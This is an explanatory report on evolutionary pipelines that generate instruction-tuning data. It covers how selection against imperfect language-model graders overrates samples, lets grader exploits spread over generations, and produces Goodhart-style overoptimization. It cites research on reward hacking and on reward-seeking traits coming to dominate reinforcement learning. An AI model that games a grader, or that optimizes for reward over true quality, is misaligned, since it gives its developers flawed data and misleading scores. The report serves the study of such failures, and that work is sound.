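# Optimization Pressure Against Language-Model Graders in Evolutionary Data Generation

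## How does an evolutionary data pipeline work?

An evolutionary data pipeline makes training examples for a language model through repeated rewriting and selection. A language model rewrites existing instructions and answers the new versions. A filter, often also a language model, removes some of the results. The rest go into the training set, and some pipelines also rewrite them in the next round. The name comes from evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods that imitate biological variation and selection. Since 2023, developers have used these pipelines to build training sets of tens of thousands to several million examples. Because the filter makes mistakes, a pipeline that keeps whatever it approves may accumulate examples that the filter wrongly approved.

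### Instruction tuning and synthetic data

A newly pretrained language model mostly continues text. Instruction tuning trains it further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses so that it answers requests. People can write these pairs by hand, but that takes time and money, and *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that human annotators tire and write mostly easy or moderately difficult instructions. The alternative is synthetic data, pairs written by a model. The survey *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe, which is to collect a small set of seed examples, have a model generate many more, filter out the bad ones, and evaluate what remains.

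Early pipelines did not use a model to filter instructions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, and prompted GPT-3 to invent more. Each prompt contained eight instructions as examples, six written by people and two from GPT-3's earlier output. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Other rules removed instructions that were too long or too short, or that mentioned images or graphs.

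The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. One author checked a random 200 samples and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct output and only 54% were correct in every part. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. A model can evidently learn a good deal from data in which nearly half the samples are flawed, so a filter's errors matter only if they are numerous or biased in the same direction. *SeRL* (2025), a self-play training method for cases with little data, still filters text with the same 0.7 overlap limit, along with keyword and length rules.

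### Evol-Instruct, step by step

Evolutionary data pipelines began with Evol-Instruct, a method Xu and colleagues developed to produce harder instructions than Self-Instruct did. Its seeds were the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset that Stanford researchers had generated with Self-Instruct. The generator, the model that writes or rewrites instructions and answers, was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. A rewrite of an existing instruction is called a mutation, and one round of mutation, checking and selection is called a generation.

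In each round the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for every instruction. Five of them are "in-depth" prompts, which make the instruction harder:

- adding constraints puts in one more requirement;
- deepening extends the depth and breadth of the question;
- concretizing replaces general concepts with specific ones;
- increasing reasoning steps turns a question that needs little thought into one that explicitly asks for several steps;
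- complicating the input attaches material to work on, such as a database table or a piece of code.

The in-depth prompts are meant to make an instruction only "a bit harder", and four of the five cap the added text at 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would hurt the trained model's ability to generalize. The sixth, "in-breadth" prompt is meant to add variety by generating a brand-new instruction from the same domain, rarer than the original but of similar length and difficulty.

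The same model then answers the new instruction, with the bare instruction as its prompt. After that comes what the paper calls elimination. A rewrite fails if any of four conditions holds:

1. The rewrite adds nothing. To find out, the program gives ChatGPT the old and the new instruction and asks whether they are equal in constraints, depth and breadth.
2. The response contains the word "sorry" and runs to fewer than 80 words, which often means that the model could not cope with the instruction.
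3. The response consists only of punctuation and stop words (words such as "the" and "of").
4. The rewrite has copied scraps of the rewriting prompt, such as the phrase "given prompt".

Only the first condition uses a model's judgment. The other three are text heuristics that a few lines of code can check. For the first condition, ChatGPT compares two instructions without seeing the response and decides only whether they differ, not whether the new one is better. None of the conditions tests whether an answer is correct.

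In an invented example, the seed is "Suggest three ways to save water at home." In round one, the program draws the prompt for adding constraints, and the generator returns "Suggest three ways to save water at home that a tenant can use without altering the plumbing or spending money." The response recommends shorter showers, full laundry loads and reusing rinse water on plants. None of the four conditions for rejection holds, so the rewrite joins the pool. In round two, the program draws the deepening prompt, but the generator only rephrases the instruction: "What are three ways for a tenant to save water at home without changing the plumbing or paying anything?" ChatGPT answers that the two versions are equal, so the rewrite fails and the round-one version returns to the pool unchanged. In round three, the program draws the prompt for adding reasoning steps, and the instruction now ends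 "estimate the liters each saves per week for four people, and rank them." The response gives 400 liters for the showers, 90 for the laundry and 60 for the rinse water. The generator may have made up these numbers, but the response passes because it is fluent and contains no apology.

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds and ended with 250,000 instructions. This took 624,000 calls to the model, three per instruction per round. If the rules had rejected nothing, the seeds and four rounds of rewrites would have totaled 260,000. The rules therefore rejected roughly 10,000 of 208,000 rewrites, or about 5%, though the published totals are round numbers and the true share could be a few points off.

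A seed and everything that evolves from it make up a lineage. In Evol-Instruct, lineages do not compete. Each gets one rewrite attempt per round regardless of earlier results, and if the attempt fails, the older version is tried again in the next round. The final training set merges the seeds with the successful rewrites from every round, so newer versions do not replace older ones. After three rounds, the water-saving lineage would contribute three samples, and a lineage with no failed rewrites would contribute four.

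Selection pressure is how strongly the filter determines which candidates survive. It depends on the number of candidates for each slot in the next generation, the strictness of the pass rule, and the number of generations. Evol-Instruct had one candidate per slot, a rule that passed roughly 95% of rewrites, and four generations. The researchers had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of instructions from 1 to 10, but used the ratings only to describe the data, not to select samples. With pressure this low, the dataset is mostly what the generator happened to write, and the filter's errors have little effect on it.

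### Stricter pass rules

Later pipelines use a language model as the filter. This report calls that model a grader, though most papers call it an LLM judge. A grader that developers have trained to output a number is a reward model. The grader's output is the grader score. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Evol-Instruct to rewrite about 1.2 million seeds, then had a large model judge the quality of each rewrite and its similarity to the seed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report describes a similar step for safety data, in which a tool paraphrases prompts into many variants and a model judge checks every variant for format, preserved intent and consistent reasoning.

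Many pipelines express the grader's verdict as a number and set a threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model (3.8 billion parameters) to rate each pair from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score 4 or more. *DKL* (2026), a method for teaching models the contents of books, keeps only those that score 10 out of 10. In the toolkit *CuratorKIT* (2026), users set the strictness in the configuration, such as 0.7 for each of two thresholds.

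A filter with a high threshold can still accept most samples. The Japanese organization LLM-jp had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write reasoning and answers for its training prompts, and then grade the results from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a sample needed a 5 on all five, the strictest rule possible on that scale. Yet between 54% and 72% of 50,000 prompts from one math collection, depending on how much reasoning the model did, still had a sample that passed this and two other filters. For another collection, the share reached 91%. The grader evidently gives full marks to most of its own work. In *DKL*, the perfect-ten rule removed only 26% of the pairs for one book and 32% for the other. It caught about 71% of the pairs that human reviewers had called ill-formed, so its false-accept rate (the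 share of bad samples that a grader approves) was about 29%. The share of samples that a filter rejects is therefore a better measure of selection pressure than its threshold.

One model often fills every role. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro invents tasks for web-browsing agents, carries them out and judges whether it succeeded. Between 69% and 85% of tasks end with an approved run. The *CuratorKIT* documentation recommends a separate judge to avoid "self-leniency".

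Selection improves the training data these pipelines produce. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) generates tasks for models that operate a computer and passes each one through five quality gates, which together accept 53%. When the gates were removed one at a time and the same small model was trained on the resulting data, its average score fell by 2.6 to 9.3 points. Without the gate for judge consistency, its score on tasks of the trained kind fell from 21.59 to 3.79. These results suggest that switching the filters off because the grader makes errors would produce a much weaker model.

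Evol-Instruct put failures back for another attempt, but in current synthetic-data frameworks "rejection is typically terminal", according to *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026).

### More candidates per slot

A pipeline can also generate several candidates and keep the best, a procedure called best-of-n when there are n candidates. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, used it in their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, to evolve the rewriting prompt rather than the examples it produces.

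The generator starts with a prompt to list ways of making an instruction harder, draw up a plan, carry it out and review the result. At each step, it rewrites a batch of ten instructions. A second model, the optimizer, reads the rewrites, lists what went wrong and writes an improved prompt. It does this five times, producing five candidate prompts. The generator then uses each candidate to rewrite 50 held-out instructions, and the candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the prompt for the next step. The loop runs for ten steps by default, after which the generator uses the final prompt to rewrite the whole dataset.

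The pipeline computes the failure rate by applying text rules to the responses. A response that opens with "Understood" or "Thank you" and closes with a question mark suggests that the rewrite no longer asks for anything. One that contains "please provide" suggests that the rewrite lost information. In a set of 50, each failure adds two percentage points to the rate, so a single odd response can decide which prompt the pipeline selects.

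The method still worked well. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.9% after training on the seeds, 63.2% with ordinary Evol-Instruct and 70.7% with the evolved prompt. In a cheaper setup, going from one candidate per step to nine raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.0%. Accuracy also rose with more steps until about the twelfth, then fell rapidly. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the prompt had accumulated superfluous text. Alternatively, the loop may have begun to fit the failure rules while making the data worse. The accuracy curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and it covers only one benchmark.

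The rules can miss bad rewrites. The researchers had a model review 200 problems that the starting prompt had rewritten, and it found one about how many crackers Nedy eats in a week. The rewrite required Nedy to eat them standing on one foot, blindfolded, while reciting the alphabet backward. The new instruction is longer and has more conditions, and a model will answer it with a number without asking for clarification, so it would pass all the text rules.

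Other systems achieve the same effect in different ways. *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) rewrites a data-generating prompt based on the samples that a judge model scored lowest, and returns to the best-scoring version whenever an update lowers the score. It uses this loop to produce test material for tutoring models rather than training data. The scoring criteria evolve along with the prompt, so the researchers warn that a higher score may mean either better data or merely a changed standard. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent repeatedly runs a question writer, a quality verifier and a scoring step, and decides when to accept a question. Each extra pass in effect produces another candidate for the same slot.

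### Survivors as parents

*Genetic Instruct* (Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to textbook evolution. It grew 512 coding questions into more than 7.5 million samples. Half the time, the generator mutates a question, using prompts adapted from WizardCoder, a version of Evol-Instruct for code. The other half, it performs crossover by writing up to 20 new questions inspired by three existing ones. A model then writes a Python solution, a parser checks its syntax, and a judge outputs Yes or No. Samples that pass join the pool and can become parents themselves. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) performs crossover more literally, blending elements of two parent texts into a hybrid.

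In the main run, one model, Mixtral-8x22B, wrote the questions, solved them and judged the solutions. The judge had to decide by reading alone whether the code would run without error and whether the solution was elegant, among other criteria. The researchers call running the code the ideal check, but they decided against it because of missing dependencies and similar obstacles. A model trained on 7.5 million of the resulting samples averaged 69.7% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Gains flattened out after about 6 million samples.

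Majumdar and colleagues compare the mutation-only version of their method with WizardCoder, which they describe as evolving only the initial seeds. Their version also breeds from new samples by adding them to the pool of parents. With the same generator, seeds and dataset size, WizardCoder averaged 65.7% and the mutation-only version averaged 66.6%, so breeding did no visible harm over three generations and may have helped slightly.

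Breeding makes lineages compete. Suppose that a grader passes 90% of samples with some feature and 60% of samples without it, that children inherit the feature, and that parents are drawn at random from the previous generation's survivors. The ratio of samples with the feature to samples without it then grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. After six generations, the number in the largest Genetic Instruct run, a population that began evenly split would have a ratio of more than 11 to 1. The growth is the same whether the feature improves the code or only makes the grader more likely to pass it.

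A pipeline can generate many rewrites without compounding the judge's mistakes. LLM-jp's researchers wrote 2,243 math problems by hand and had gpt-oss-120b attempt 100 variations on each. A model judge removed those with wrong reasoning or answers, leaving about 150,000. None of these became a parent for further rewrites, so any bad sample the judge missed did not produce others.

| Pipeline | What mutates | Who grades | Pass rule | Do survivors breed? |
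|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues | Nothing directly; new instructions imitate eight examples | No model | Word overlap below 0.7, plus text rules | Yes, as two of the eight examples |
| Evol-Instruct, Xu and colleagues | Instructions | Text rules and one ChatGPT comparison | None of four failure conditions | One rewrite per lineage per round, pass or fail |
| Auto Evol-Instruct, Zeng and colleagues | The rewriting prompt | Text rules | Lowest failure rate of five candidates | Only the winner |
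| Genetic Instruct, Majumdar and colleagues | Coding questions | The generator itself, in the main run | Code parses and the judge answers Yes | Yes |
| Math problems in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Handwritten problems | A model judge | Reasoning and answer judged correct | No |

### Three questions for experiment

Selection may exploit the grader's blind spots, which are kinds of samples that the grader consistently scores too high. An exploit is a feature that raises the grader score without raising true quality. True quality means how good a sample is by the standard the designers care about. They can estimate it by asking experts, running code or checking a proof. If a loop exploits its grader, the grader score should keep rising over the generations while an independent estimate of true quality stalls or falls.

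If the grader prefers one style or topic, selection could make others rarer, even if every surviving sample is good. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tag-Evol* that a fixed set of rewriting strategies already limits variety, because the generator has its own preferences. To isolate the grader's effect, an experimenter can compare the selected data with an equally large set from a loop that discards samples at random. One proposed remedy is an archive such as MAP-Elites, which keeps the best sample of each kind.

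Errors may spread from parents to descendants. *Tag-Evol* gives the accumulation of errors over repeated rounds as a reason for avoiding iteration, but does not present this as a measured result. An experimenter could test it by planting known errors among the parents and counting how many of their descendants still carry them after each generation, with and without the grader.

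## Why would selecting by an imperfect grader go wrong?

A sample can get a high grader score because it is good or because the grader overrated it. A pipeline that keeps the highest scorers cannot separate these cases, so it selects for overrating along with quality. The harm depends mostly on how often the grader makes very large errors and whether those errors favor bad samples.

### Score as quality plus error

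In a simple model, the grader's score is S = Q + E, where Q is true quality and E is the grader's error. Q and E are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a poor grader, since half the variance in its scores is noise. The pipeline draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

Each score is the sum of two independent normal variables, quality and error, so it is also normal, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 3.55. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that expected score, or about 1.77.

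Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. When both means are zero, a sample with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

Selection therefore acts on quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With a better grader, whose error variance is a quarter of the variance in quality, 80% of the winner's score would come from quality. Keeping every sample above a pass mark has much the same effect as picking the best from a pool of candidates. If the pipeline in the example kept the top 1% of all samples, their scores would average 3.77, and half of that would again be error.

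The grader in this example is unbiased, because its errors average zero over all candidates. It still overrates the winner by 1.77 points, since a large positive error helps a candidate win. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest bid usually comes from someone who guessed too high, so the winner overpays. The average grader score of the samples a data pipeline selects is therefore a poor estimate of their quality, even if the grader did well on a random test set.

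Noise of this kind only reduces the gain from selection. A random pick would have an expected quality of 0 and a perfect grader's pick 2.51, so the noisy grader still achieves 71% of the possible gain. Adding candidates always helps, although each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. If all grader errors were like this, the right response to a bad grader would be to draw more candidates.

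### When more selection lowers quality

Quality falls as selection gets stricter only if the grader's errors have a heavier tail than quality does, or if high scores correlate with bad features.

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are fairly common. If a grader's errors are normally distributed, one at least five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million samples, so a sample with a very high score almost has to be good as well as overrated. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, an extreme score most likely comes from a mediocre sample with a huge error.

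An exploit can create such a tail. Suppose quality and error have the same normal distributions as before, but one candidate in 1,000 has a feature that makes the grader add 10 points. These candidates are otherwise like the rest, with the same average quality.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if no exploit existed |
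|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 0.97 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 12.1 | 1.06 | 2.72 |

The chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one carrier is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If the pool contains a carrier, one almost always wins, and the expected quality of a lone carrier is the same as that of a random draw. Up to roughly 150 candidates, the benefit of having more ordinary candidates to choose from outweighs this risk. Beyond that, quality falls while the score keeps rising, which is overoptimization. A pool of 10,000 usually holds about ten carriers, so the grader can choose among them, and quality begins to recover slightly.

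An exploit this rare is easy to miss in testing. A team that checked the grader on 500 random samples would have a 61% chance of seeing none that contain the exploit.

Errors that are independent of quality cannot make the winner worse than a random draw on average, however heavy their tail. Higher quality still improves a candidate's chance of winning, whatever error it receives, so selection can lose its benefit but does not favor low quality. The winner can be worse than a random draw on average only if error is linked to low quality. If the feature in the example also lowered true quality by 2 points, the winner of 1,000 candidates would have an expected quality of about −0.3, and the team would do better to pick at random. The cracker problem from Auto Evol-Instruct, with its blindfold and its backward alphabet, could be such a case, because a grader that mistook extra conditions for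 difficulty would reward the conditions that spoil the problem.

Goodhart's law is the general adage for all this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides it into four kinds:

- Regressional: the score contains noise, and selection picks up some of the noise. This is the normal case worked out above.
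- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. For example, longer answers may really be better in the data that trained the grader, but not when they run to several pages.
- Causal: a feature goes together with quality without producing it. Informative answers, for instance, tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields long answers that are no more informative.
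- Adversarial: the generator actively manipulates the grader.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Measuring overoptimization requires many reliable judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its score as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy's scores to select responses or train a language model, and tracked how the gold score changed.

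They plotted the results against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization had moved the generator's outputs from where they started. It is computed by taking the outputs that the optimized system produces, finding the factor by which each one's probability has changed, and averaging the logarithms of those factors. The divergence is zero if the system has not changed.

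For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the generator's ordinary outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-n makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times likelier, and averaging the logarithm over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this comes to 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly because each tenfold increase in candidates adds at most about 2.3. The formula assumes that scores never tie. If they do, it gives only an upper bound, and the difference matters for language-model judges with coarse scales. If a judge gives top marks to half of all candidates and the pipeline breaks ties at random, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many candidates the pipeline draws.

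In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n followed

gain = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the decline sets in. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Divergence grows slowly with n, so if quality peaked at 100 candidates, the formula predicts that the gain would reach zero at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, which updates the generator's weights to raise the proxy score, they fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then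 falls.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality declined later under optimization against them. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Generator size made surprisingly little difference. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

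Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failures, in which selection reaches outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, because, as explained above, normal noise alone cannot make quality fall. They did not expect adversarial failures, because they considered their models too weak to produce them. Those were GPT-3 models, so neither this expectation nor the result on generator size is strong evidence about current generators. The gold model is also a limitation, because if it shares a blind spot with the proxies, an output that exploits it counts as a success.

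How much data does a grader need before it can support a given amount of selection? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer. They model the choice as picking the best of many normal draws with the help of M pairwise comparisons and a divergence budget K, and prove that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

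The smaller of log M and K limits how much selection can improve quality. Comparisons provide limited information about which outputs are best, and once selection has used it up, moving further from the original generator cannot improve quality and may reduce it. The budget should therefore grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

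The three researchers tested the part of the law about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on different numbers of comparisons (M), from 600 to 300,000, and used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. They then recorded the highest gold score at any pool size. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can hardly distinguish it from √log M. Either way, more data brings small returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Developers who merely prompt a judge can't use the law to work out how many candidates it can support, because such a judge has no M in this sense.

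Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true quality may change as selection gets stronger: it may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. They present a theorem that under best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded measure of true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. The theorem is too broad as stated, because quality rises, falls and rises again in the table above, and capping extreme quality values would not change that. For best-of-n, it does hold if expected quality changes direction no more than once as the score goes up, so it would cover a grader with a single troublesome range at the top of its scale.

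A team that sees quality improve between 10 and 50 candidates cannot assume it will keep improving at 500. An early dip in quality also does not prove that the grader is useless.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Divergence from the original generator is not a reliable measure of danger, so a method that stays close to the generator is not necessarily safe. Gao and colleagues warned against using divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning needed much more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example of this problem.

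Suppose a generator has three possible outputs, each with probability 1/3. All three are worthless, but the grader gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. One optimizer shifts the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and another shifts them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first moves about twenty times as far from the original distribution, with a divergence of 0.280 compared with 0.013. Its average score falls from 0.33 to 0.15 because it moves away from the grader's mistake. The second optimizer raises its score to 0.40 without improving quality. Distance therefore does not measure what matters, which is whether the outputs move toward the grader's errors.

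Wahi uses this to compare three ways of optimizing against a score: updating a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Evolutionary data pipelines use at least two of them. Genetic Instruct selects samples, and Auto Evol-Instruct selects a prompt that shapes the whole dataset.

Selection can return only what the generator produces. Its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces that exploit and how many candidates the pipeline draws. Weight updates have no such limit in practice, because training can turn an output that almost never appears into a common one. Prompt changes fall somewhere between the two and are harder to predict, since one added line can alter every output while a long addition may do almost nothing. Reading the prompt does not reveal how the generator will respond to it, so a cap on the number of edits is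 no substitute for a cap on divergence.

None of the three is safest in general. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation for five possible outputs, without running a language model. In the first version, the grader overrates two rare outputs, which make up 3.5% and 0.5% of the generator's output. Best-of-n raises average quality from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as it selects the rarest output more and more often. The formula puts this peak at 8 candidates. By 100 candidates, quality is down to 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection. A stand-in for prompt optimization ends at 0.60. It can shift the probabilities only along one line and only so far, so it cannot concentrate on the rare outputs.

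In the second version, the grader overrates the most common output instead. Quality declines from the start under best-of-n and under the stand-in for weight updates. It also falls under the restricted prompt method, to 0.04. Limiting how far a method can move helps against distant errors but not against errors the generator already makes often.

### How an exploit spreads over generations

A single round of selection can increase an exploit's frequency only by a limited factor. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as common, and a filter that passes a fraction a of samples can make it at most 1/a times as common. Evol-Instruct's filter passed about 95% of rewrites, so one round could have raised an exploit's share by at most about 5%, for example from 0.1% of samples to about 0.105%.

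Breeding removes this limit because an inherited advantage compounds. If carriers of the exploit survive three times as often as other samples, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers triples each generation. Starting from 0.1%, the carriers' share is 0.3% after one generation, 7.5% after four, 42% after six and 98% after ten. If carriers survive only 1.5 times as often, their share is about 5% after ten generations and 77% after twenty. A team that inspected a few hundred samples after the second generation would find few carriers in the first case and almost none in the second.

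The survival ratio is limited because no exploit can raise a sample's pass rate above 100%. If ordinary samples pass 60% of the time, samples with the exploit can survive at most 1.67 times as often. A ratio of three is possible only if at most a third of ordinary samples pass. An exploit can therefore spread faster under a strict filter than under a lenient one, although a strict filter also selects harder for real quality. A panel of graders with different weaknesses may lower the ratio, because fewer exploits would work on all of them.

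The calculation assumes both inheritance and competition between lineages. If samples don't inherit the exploit, it appears in 0.1% of new samples each round, selection raises that to 0.3%, and the next round starts again from 0.1%. Evol-Instruct has no competition between lineages, so a sample with the exploit leaves no more descendants than any other. The number of samples with the exploit can still grow if rewriting keeps introducing it into new lineages, but roughly steadily rather than exponentially. Both conditions can hold in Genetic Instruct. An archive that lets samples compete only with others of their own kind would confine some of the damage.

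Auto Evol-Instruct is a special case because its competing candidates are versions of one prompt. A run with ten steps and five candidates per step generates 50 prompts. If one in 1,000 prompts contained an exploit that would win selection, the run would have about a 5% chance of selecting one. But an exploit that lasted to the final prompt could affect every sample in the dataset.

Chance also matters in small populations, because a single carrier may leave no descendants despite its advantage. If the number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for a large population, a lone carrier's line eventually dies out 42% of the time with a ratio of 1.5 and about 6% of the time with a ratio of three. Two runs of the same pipeline can therefore end up with different exploits, or one of them with none.

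Children do not always inherit a feature, since the generator rewrites the text and may remove it. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution by natural selection, handles both effects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for the training of language models:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E[w·Δz].

In a data pipeline, z is the amount of some trait in a sample, for example 1 if the sample carries the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Relative fitness, w, is the sample's number of descendants divided by the average number. The first term, selection, is positive when samples with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term, transmission, covers differences between parents and their descendants. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), which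 applies the equation to the evolution of institutions, gives mutation as an example.

If rewriting removes the exploit with a survival ratio of three from 40% of the children that would inherit it, then in the first generation selection adds 0.20 percentage points to its share of 0.1% and transmission removes 0.12, which leaves 0.18%. The exploit still spreads, but it grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of three and eventually levels off at 40% of the population. With a survival ratio of 1.5, the same rate of loss gives a factor of 0.9, and the exploit disappears. Heavy rewriting can therefore protect a pipeline from weak exploits if the generator does not keep reintroducing them.

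The selection term contains only a covariance, so a trait can spread without causing higher scores, as long as it occurs in samples that score well for other reasons. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues cite Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also had floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by using reinforcement learning to train a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. After training, they tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions.

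When the suggestions in the training questions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the model ended up ignoring wrong suggestions. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of three did. The Price equation matched the average measured change to within 0.016 in every condition. The reward contained no error. Following the suggestion spread because it usually went along with being correct during training.

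For data generation, this means that even a perfect grader would not prevent every unwanted trait from spreading. If the good answers in the seed set share some habit, selection for good answers will favor the habit too. The experiment concerns weight updates in one small model, but the equation holds for any population whose members leave unequal numbers of copies. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting. It does not make forecasts, because it needs the actual change in each step. Runs with identical settings diverged, which suggests that forecasting would be hard.

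Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can quantify arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One prediction is that, with the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reasoning about what will earn a reward. The blog post *Physics of RL* reports a similar result in a toy model. Reward-seeking comes to dominate when the training tasks are diverse enough, even if it is very rare at the start, but a rarer start requires more diversity.

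The same should hold for evolving data, though neither work tests this. A trick that fools the grader only on chemistry questions stops raising scores once a rewrite changes the subject, while a trick that works on any subject can keep raising them in every generation. A pipeline that covers many topics would then tend to accumulate the tricks that fool the grader most generally.

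## What do language-model graders misjudge?

Graders make some errors far more often than others, so selecting by their scores pushes a dataset in particular directions. Researchers usually look for these errors by planting a known flaw in a good answer and checking whether the score drops. For example, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then add flaws of 22 types, such as misspellings, wrong facts, ignored formatting requests and arithmetic slips. Students checked the resulting 1,884 flawed answers and 516 answers with harmless edits such as paraphrases.

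On average, the five graders missed more than half of the flaws, even with the best prompts. The table shows how often an edit left GPT-4 Turbo's score unchanged, first when the prompt asked only for an explanation and a score, and then when it also included a scoring rubric.

| Edit | Score unchanged, simple prompt | Score unchanged, with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in long-form writing | 57% | 85% |
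| Factual errors | 54% | 73% |
| Ignored instructions | 57% | 80% |
| Reasoning and calculation errors | 25% | 33% |
| Harmless edits | 71% | 96% |

The rubric distinguished flaws from harmless edits better than the simple prompt did for every kind of flaw except those in long-form writing. With the simple prompt, the score changed after 29% of harmless edits, so much of the apparent detection was noise. With that prompt, factual errors changed the score 17 percentage points more often than harmless edits did, compared with 23 points more often with the rubric. Doddapaneni and colleagues read the results as showing that the simple prompt catches more flaws, as it appears to when harmless edits are ignored.

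Some graders also described a flaw correctly in their explanation but did not lower the score, so a filter that uses only the score loses that information.

Graders have improved since then. In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on JudgeBench, a benchmark where graders pick the objectively correct one of two responses. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96%. The miss rates from 2024 are out of date for the best graders. But pipelines that score millions of samples often use small, cheap models, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was right only 64.5% of the time. A filter that scores samples one at a time also has no better answer to compare them with, as a grader on JudgeBench does.

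### Length, format and confident tone
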